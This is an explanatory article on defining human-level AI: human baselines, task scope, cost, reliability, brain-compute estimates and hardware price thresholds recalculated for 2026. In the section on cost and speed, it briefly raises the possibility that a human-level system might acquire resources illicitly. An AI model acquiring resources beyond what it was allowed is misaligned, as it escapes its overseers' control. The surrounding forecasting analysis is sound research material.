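# How milestones for human-level AI are defined: hardware, task performance and cognitive organisation

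## What a definition of human-level AI has to specify

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Researchers, companies and forecasters treat its arrival as a milestone. Many of them use the term almost interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad rather than narrow ability, usually at or above the human level. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend on how it is defined, and no definition is generally accepted. Some definitions are based on how a computer's hardware compares with the brain, others on how well a system performs tasks compared with people, and others on whether the system's internal organisation resembles that of human cognition.

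The earliest known use of the term AGI, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), contains traces of all three ideas. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was writing about arms races and about machines that could run a war economy without people. Such systems would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", would "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and would be usable almost anywhere in industry or war that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The comparison with the brain is a hardware criterion, and usefulness in place of people is a performance criterion. The clause about general knowledge comes closest to a requirement on how a mind works, but Gubrud let designers choose whether to copy the brain and did not require the systems to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace human brains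 in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

Gubrud's usage did not catch on. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's 1997 article only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, quotes the book's description of AGI, which includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. Gubrud's definition did not require any ability that the job did not need, so the term had two rather different meanings almost from the start.

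### Which human

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, described human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. It then listed questions this description leaves open, about cost, availability and how much of human behaviour counts. A definition also has to specify which human the AI is compared with.

The standard for human-level AI varies widely depending on which humans the system is compared with. The lowest level in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is performance at or slightly above that of an unskilled human. The framework calls systems "expert" only if they perform at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence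 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, describe a much higher standard that some forecasters use, which requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which human it is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, a score of 57% against their educated adult. A few months later, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, already have general intelligence. They used the individual human as their standard, who makes mistakes and has mastered few fields, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. The two groups also differ about abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues found current models particularly weak in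 long-term memory storage, while Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence does not require mastery of every cognitive task, since no person has mastered them all.

Definitions that cover every job compare a machine with a workforce of specialists, a standard that no individual meets. In *What is AGI?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser considered giving a machine a vocational exam for each economically important job, and doubted that any one person could pass a long list of them. He defended the idea by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine that thinks fast and never sleeps would need far less time.

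*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more generally that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. It adds that people are not general in any formal sense, since their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks to which they have adapted. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That seems right, but a sociological comparison can still be precise if somebody specifies which people to compare against and tests them.

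A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks that the AI attempts. The tasks usually form a benchmark, a fixed set with a scoring rule. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions as the AI. Testers would then report what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms. One possible threshold is to beat the median on every ability, and a much harder one is to reach the 99th percentile on each. Beating the best person in the sample would be harder still, but testers cannot easily estimate the uncertainty in a maximum score.

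Few existing baselines look like that. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of convenience samples, such as graduate students, and comparisons in which people and models answer different sets of questions. They propose using the whole world population instead. If *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is L = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in a hundred gets right is at level 2, and a question that one in a thousand gets right is at level 3. Nobody has tested the world's population, so the team had a language model estimate *p* from the results of real samples, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and descriptions of who took them. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results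 from those of a subgroup, which requires much less extrapolation than estimating the whole world's results from those of schoolchildren.

### Which abilities, and whether the body counts

Taken literally, "everything a human can do" is too strong a standard for human-level AI. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters, where AI cannot fully compete for the job if a few diners insist on a human, but this limit is unimportant. The case is harder if machines cut hair slightly worse than people do, but so cheaply that every hairdresser loses their job. If this does not count as matching people, AI could displace every worker without ever being human-level. But if it does count, the standard moves closer to whether buyers prefer the machine, and many ordinary machines already meet that.

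Authors usually stipulate which tasks count. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in AI Impacts' expert surveys, covers every task except those where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers only "most economically valuable work".

Older standards for human-level AI tend to include physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would grease a car and have a fight as well as read Shakespeare, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The "coffee test", based on a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter a stranger's kitchen and work out how to make coffee. In the Levels of AGI framework, by contrast, physical skills add to a system's generality but are not a prerequisite for it.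 Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. His case is good evidence that a mind can be general with little use of its body, but not that a machine confined to text could do a nurse's job. Anyone forecasting employment needs a definition that covers such jobs.

### Cost and speed

AI Impacts distinguishes two senses of "human-level" that common usage conflates. A system is "human-level at any cost" if it can reproduce what a person does, no matter how expensive or slow it is. It is "human-level at human cost" if it is also as cheap as a person and can work in the same situations.

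AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) puts the cost of an hour of a person's work at very roughly $100. A system that does the same work for $5,000 is human-level at any cost, but hardly any employer would replace staff with it. If the price falls to $80, the system becomes human-level at human cost. Speed also affects the cost. A machine that rents for $20 an hour but needs ten hours to do what a person does in one costs $200, and the customer waits ten times as long.

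Even an expensive human-level system matters for how people will respond to human-level AI, and for whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly. Replacing workers and growing the economy very fast depend on a cheap one. AI Impacts saw some reason to expect the cheap system soon after the expensive one, because few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human. It declined to estimate the gap, since an early system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive.

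A model may also have no single hourly price to compare with a person's. The philosopher Toby Ord, working from data published by the evaluation group METR, notes that a software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. A model's cost depends on how much text it processes and generates, which need not grow in proportion to the hours a person would take, so the same model could be cheaper than a person on short tasks and more expensive on long ones.

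### Reliability, tools and availability

A definition of human-level AI has to specify how often a system must succeed at a task, because the output of current models depends partly on chance. Burnell and colleagues warn that one system's results on the same task can vary wildly between runs, particularly when the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes finishes a twenty-step task on only about 36% of attempts. The date of the milestone could shift a good deal depending on whether the definition requires a system to succeed once or nearly always. People also fail, and Chen and colleagues object that industry leaders demand a perfect reliability of AI that nobody requires of an individual human.

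A definition also has to specify what counts as part of the system. A model usually runs with software around it, called a harness, that supplies tools, keeps memory between requests and connects the model to the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole. They accept the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. If the system can search the web, for example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search. They argue that the people in the human baseline should at least have the same tools as the system.

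A system could meet all these conditions in a laboratory without affecting anyone outside it. The HLMI definition includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but other forecasts are about adoption or its consequences. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains from electrification in American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

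### Why the first system to qualify would exceed people

If a system must match people at every skill to count as human-level, it qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches the human standard. A system that calculates and translates far better than people but plans only half as well would not qualify. By the time its developers had brought its planning up to the human standard, its other skills would be at least as far ahead as before, and probably further. For this reason, AI Impacts expects the first "human-level" machine to look "very super-human".

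Gubrud had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a computer that could reason like a person would also work without tiring, draw directly on databases and fast processors, and could be copied without each copy needing a twenty-year education.

Test results show this unevenness. Romero and colleagues cite models that scored 85–88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70%. They also cite a 2025 evaluation in which the best AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, reached only 50–70% of human performance. Models have improved a great deal since, but a definition that requires AI to match people at everything still isn't met until the last ability reaches human level.

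One could instead call a system human-level when its strengths make up for its weaknesses. AI Impacts considered this and found it hard to define meaningfully, because a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a person. But systems that fail the strict standard on a few skills could already be replacing workers or speeding up research. The date on which AI meets that standard is therefore better read as a latest date for such changes, which could begin earlier.

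### How hardware and software combine

Hardware criteria need a unit. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over many examples to improve its outputs. Running it means using the finished numbers to produce an answer. Training compute is a total in FLOP, whereas the computing power needed to run a model is a rate in FLOP/s. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, carries out 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Even specialists mix up totals and rates, as Sarma and colleagues do when they at one point describe training compute as operations per second. A brain-compute estimate is the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain's useful processing, so it does not include the compute needed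 for training.

AI Impacts calls hardware human-level when it performs as many computations per second as a brain at no more than the cost of a human. It calls software human-level when the software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour that a human can. Together they would give human-level AI at human cost, but better hardware can also make up for less efficient software, and vice versa. For example, software a tenth as efficient as the brain would need hardware that delivers ten times the brain's computations for the same money.

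Human-level hardware is therefore not necessary for human-level AI, because better software could manage with less. It is not sufficient either, because nobody may yet know how to write the software. The trade-off between hardware and software also assumes a program that can do the task at all, given enough computing power. A chess program can only play chess, even on a computer a billion times faster than the brain. Sarma and colleagues accordingly treat thresholds in computing power as a supplementary guide for policy, because outsiders can sometimes observe inputs more easily than abilities, but a given level of input does not determine what a system can do.

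The impact of human-level software depends on whether enough cheap hardware exists when it is developed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world in which plenty of suitable computers already exist. Their owners could switch them to running the new software, and one powerful system would quickly become a great many. If the software comes before cheap hardware, the first human-level systems will resemble the $5,000-an-hour machine, and they will not affect employment until the price falls.

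## Estimating the computing power of the brain

A hardware criterion for human-level AI requires a figure for the brain in FLOP/s. The brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can look this figure up as they would for a computer chip. Researchers have to infer it from what they know about neurons, and their estimates range from about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second to 10<sup>43</sup>. Much of this spread exists because some researchers estimate what it would take to simulate the brain in detail, while others estimate what it would take to do the same tasks.

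### What a figure in FLOP/s means for a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. The computer does not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

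Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You could study the steel bridge and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but a better design might need far fewer. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer until somebody says what the comparison is for, and Carlsmith thinks the same is true of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain".

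Simulating the brain is a different goal, and the computing power it requires depends on the level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made very rough estimates for whole brain emulation at several levels. A spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires, would need 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A model of the neurons' electrical behaviour would need 10<sup>22</sup>, one that includes the brain's metabolism 10<sup>25</sup>, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules 10<sup>43</sup>. Carlsmith notes that the 10<sup>18</sup> figure does not fit the method behind the others, which would give 10<sup>19</sup> (10<sup>15</sup> elements × 10 FLOP × 1,000 updates a second). In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to expect that the necessary detail lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolic model, two levels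 whose computing estimates differ by a factor of ten million.

Simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an Nvidia chip that has about 2×10<sup>10</sup> transistors and runs at about 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume that simulating it takes one FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting the brain's parts could similarly overestimate its computing power, but it could also give too low a figure if the parts that matter are smaller than the ones counted.

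### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and the neuron fires if its voltage crosses a threshold. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals correctly can leave out most of the biology.

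The main calculation is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. The simplest model of an arriving spike adds the strength of the synapse to the neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. His high figure of 100 FLOP covers a more elaborate model, in which the effect of each spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds at a cost of 40 FLOP, and leaves something over for complications. The range is then:

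- Low: 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s
- High: 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, a very simple rule needs about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, need 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks these equations include more detail than the task requires. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and he allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for it, though several experts favoured methods that would only double the computation needed for a network that does not learn. He rounds heavily and keeps 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s as the range for the total.

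Of the three inputs, the FLOP per spike changes the estimate most, by a factor of 100, while the other two change it by a factor of ten each. Older estimates differ from Carlsmith's mainly because they assume that neurons fire much more often. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10<sup>14</sup> connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2×10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one calculation per spike, the same connections need only 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The brain's energy use is good evidence for the lower rates. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

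Whether synapses are counted at every time-step or only when a spike arrives matters even more, although this choice does not appear in the formula. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step. With steps of one millisecond, 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s even at one FLOP per step, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the figure from counting only spikes. Carlsmith counts spikes, because a synapse whose strength is not changing needs no computation between them. That seems reasonable for an estimate of the work that has to be done, but a computer that cannot skip the idle synapses would need the larger number of FLOP/s.

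### Scaling up from a part of the brain

One way to estimate the brain's computing power without deciding which parts of a neuron matter is to find a region whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computation required. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) does this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and his robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each similar detection, so matching the retina would take 10<sup>6</sup> × 100 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

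Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3×10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

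Moravec's estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, and said the figure was for efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. It is a fairly pure estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance.

The retina does more than Moravec accounted for, such as anticipating motion and signalling that an expected flash has not appeared. Carlsmith therefore also considered neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the spikes leaving the retina. They imply 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. These estimates are uncertain. One network needs about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share it, but about 2×10<sup>9</sup> per cell for the 5 to 15 cells of a typical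 experiment. Carlsmith used the lower figure. Predicting every spike may also take much more computation than performing the retina's tasks.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds another large uncertainty. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The ratio of their masses is also disputed, because Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams and another author 0.4 grams. Depending on the ratio used, scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for the brain, and scaling up the estimates based on neural networks gives 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

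Carlsmith made a similar estimate using the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, uses 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith guesses that truly human-level classification would take 100 times more computation, or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, and that it occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s by that fraction of the brain gives 10<sup>15</sup>–10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses widen the range to 10<sup>13</sup>–3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

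He calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the fraction of the cortex is well defined, since asking for it may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Kurzweil's 2005 estimates rely on the same kind of fraction. They scale up from simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum, and came to 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second.

### Limits from energy and communication

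Landauer's principle may give an upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to the principle, a computer that erases one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3×10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7×10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or about 10<sup>19</sup> with multiplier circuits like those in use in 2020.

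This does not settle the upper end, because the brain could in principle compute without erasing bits. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors can take a vast number of FLOP but erases nothing, because the factors and the number determine each other. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the brain erases many more bits than the number of FLOP needed to match it. He largely defers to them, so the ceiling rests partly on expert judgement about how biological hardware works.

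The last method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can search a large network by following its connections. If neurons are the points of a network and synapses the connections, each spike through a synapse traverses one edge. The brain's score is 1.8–3.2×10<sup>14</sup> synapses times 0.1–2 spikes per second, or 0.18–6.4×10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. The best computer on the 2014 list reached 2.3×10<sup>13</sup> TEPS, near the bottom of this range.

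To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two scores for eight leading supercomputers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, gives the ratio as 500–600 FLOP/s per TEPS, which puts the brain at 10<sup>16</sup>–3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts presents the TEPS measure as fairly independent of estimates based on computation, but the conversion makes it less so. The converted estimate multiplies synapses by firing rate, as the mechanistic method does, and then allows 500–600 FLOP per spike because engineers built supercomputers with that ratio. Carlsmith also reports a rough comparison by Paul Christiano, who judged the brain's capacity to move information to be no better than a V100's, which would suggest 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less.

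| Source | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Signals between neurons | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup>–3×10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Energy limit, 8-bit operations | at most 10<sup>21</sup> |
| AI Impacts | TEPS, converted to FLOP/s | 10<sup>16</sup>–3×10<sup>17</sup> |
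| Moravec | Robot vision and the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections × calculations per second | 2×10<sup>16</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation: spiking, electrical, metabolic | 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> |

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. These are subjective probabilities. His favoured figure is the midpoint of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, so it depends largely on that method. He also warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low numbers.

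### Does the count leave out too much?

Computation inside dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, could raise the estimate greatly. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can interact, so the neuron may do more than add them up. Dettmers (2015), in a critique of Kurzweil, allowed for such processing and estimated about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. In 2005, Kurzweil had given an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup>, allowing 1,000 calculations per spike for dendritic processing.

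The most concrete evidence in Carlsmith's report is a 2020 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers and about 2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. At that rate, 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would need 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range. When the team removed the currents through one type of receptor from the model neuron, a small network with a single hidden layer could reproduce its output.

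It is unclear what this result implies about the brain's computing power. The team thought a smaller network might well be enough, and the brain may not need the precision with which they were predicting voltages and spikes. Needing a large network to predict a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron can do whatever the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger.

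Carlsmith also gives an argument, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then another adviser to Open Philanthropy, that dendrites cannot add much to the computation required. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding on an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and transform the sum before the cell body combines the results, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP. Dendrites divide like a tree, so a neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, and the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

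This argument works only if the model already spends computation on every input at every time-step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives, which for 1,000 synapses at one spike a second means about one FLOP per millisecond. A hundred branches that each need 10 FLOP every millisecond would then multiply the total by about 1,000. He replies that many models use fewer branches, and that a computer may not have to update them so often. Even without those reductions, counting every synapse every millisecond and multiplying by 11 gives roughly 10<sup>18</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Dendrites are therefore a good reason to doubt the 10<sup>17</sup> ceiling, but the tree argument, if it holds, keeps the estimate well below 10<sup>21</sup>.

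Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, add less uncertainty to the estimate. They seem to process some information. In zebrafish, cells of one glial type track failed actions and prompt the animal to change its behaviour. But the brain has about one glial cell per neuron, not the ten long given in textbooks, and by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if modelling each glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including them would only about double the total.

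The possibility that molecules also compute is harder to dismiss. Proteins inside a neuron interact in enormous numbers, and a 2002 estimate that counted them as processors reached 10<sup>21</sup> calculations per second. Carlsmith's main reply is that many of these processes take seconds or minutes, whereas spikes take milliseconds. Some experts add that a neuron receives and sends too little information to be doing anything very complicated in between. Carlsmith points out that this second argument is weaker than it sounds. Neurons are very unlikely to factor large numbers, but factoring shows that a small input and output do not by themselves limit the work between them. RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, and factoring it took about 900 years of processor time.

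Numerical precision matters much less. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith expects 8 bits to be enough. Studies he cites estimate the brain's own precision at 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse. A chip that can process four 8-bit numbers in place of one 32-bit number performs about four times as many operations. A comparison with the brain should therefore use the computer's 8-bit speed, but a fourfold error is small beside a 10,000-fold range.

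The more practical worry is memory. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory, and can access it fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, but real machines often fall short. Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of the synapses in his very large brain simulation. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time-step. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for the whole brain.

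Speed of memory access may matter more than storage capacity. At 10<sup>14</sup> spikes a second and one byte per synapse, a simple model must fetch 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a second to do 10<sup>14</sup> additions. Processors can usually do many operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from main memory, so such a model would leave most of their arithmetic units idle. AI Impacts suspects that communication limits the brain too, since the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy on sending signals. A computer that runs many copies of the same system can reduce the problem by fetching each number once and using it for all of them. A computer running a single copy can't share fetches this way, so it may need much more hardware than one would estimate from FLOP/s alone.

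## Hardware that matches a brain at human cost

An estimate of the brain's computing power becomes a milestone when it is given a price. AI Impacts did this in its December 2017 forecast of human-level hardware, meaning hardware that matches a brain at human cost. Nine years later, the calculation can be repeated with current chip specifications and prices.

### The 2017 forecast

The threshold is based on a wage of $100 an hour. Computers often last about three years, or 26,000 hours, so a machine that costs $100 an hour over its lifetime could cost about $2.6 million to buy. AI Impacts had estimated from communication speeds that the brain performs 1–34×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Dividing that range by $2.6 million gives 0.4–13×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, and hardware is human-level once a dollar buys that much.

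This budget is generous because it counts every hour of the day and night. A person who works 40 hours a week works about 6,200 hours over three years. A machine that ran for only those hours could cost no more than about $620,000.

The forecast then uses one formula:

T = log<sub>R</sub>(H/C)

- T is the number of years until hardware reaches the threshold. It is negative if hardware has already passed it.
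- H is the threshold, 0.4–13×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar.
- C is what a dollar bought in 2017, which AI Impacts put at 0.3–30×10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s for cheap hardware.
- R is the factor by which C grows each year, from 1.16 to 1.78. The low end matches the slow progress of the years before 2017, and the high end matches a longer-run trend of tenfold every four years.

The logarithm counts how many years of growth it takes to multiply C up to H. The two extreme cases are:

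- Earliest: log<sub>1.16</sub>(0.4×10<sup>10</sup> / 30×10<sup>9</sup>) = −14 years
- Latest: log<sub>1.16</sub>(13×10<sup>10</sup> / 0.3×10<sup>9</sup>) = 41 years

The milestone therefore falls between about 2004 and 2059. Both extremes use the slow growth rate, since slower growth moves the date further from the present in either direction. With R at 1.78, the same values of H and C give a range of only about 2014 to 2028.

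AI Impacts warned that the width of the range did not mean much, because it came from combining several loose ranges. A calculation with full probability distributions gave −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of brain-compute estimates. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider at 40%, and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed in 2017, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

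### The same calculation in 2026

The B200 is a graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies use in data centres. Its maker, NVIDIA, publishes speeds for a board of eight, and some of these speeds assume that the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Without that assumption, those speeds halve, and one B200 performs at most 2.25×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 4.5×10<sup>15</sup> with 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith expects 8-bit precision to be enough for matching the brain.

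The median advertised price to rent a B200 was $7.99 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers. The $100 an hour that a person costs would therefore rent about 12.5 of these chips, which together perform 2.8×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits or 5.6×10<sup>16</sup> at 8 bits.

Buying is much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4×10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number. This is roughly 1.75×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits, above AI Impacts' threshold range, and half as much at 16 bits, within the range.

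The table gives the hourly cost of matching a brain, using Carlsmith's low and high estimates from counting signals between neurons and the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s he considers more likely than not to be enough. For purchased chips, it spreads the price over three years of continuous use.

| Brain-compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Renting, 16-bit | Renting, 8-bit | Buying chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
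| Low: 10<sup>13</sup> | $0.04 | $0.02 | $0.002 |
| Middle: 10<sup>15</sup> | $3.55 | $1.78 | $0.22 |
| High: 10<sup>17</sup> | $355 | $178 | $22 |

Hardware has clearly passed the milestone for the low and middle estimates. Whether it has passed for the high estimate depends on how the user pays. The purchase price covers only the chips, while the rental price also includes servers, electricity, a building and the provider's profit. Customers who reserve in advance pay less. Sarı gives a median of $5.02 an hour for a reserved B300, a newer chip with the same 8-bit speed, which brings the high estimate down to about $112 an hour.

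Precision can also determine whether hardware meets the milestone in the high case. With 4-bit numbers, B200s can perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for $89 an hour. But 4 bits is slightly below the lowest precision that Carlsmith's sources suggest for the strength of a synapse, so this is a doubtful way to reach the milestone.

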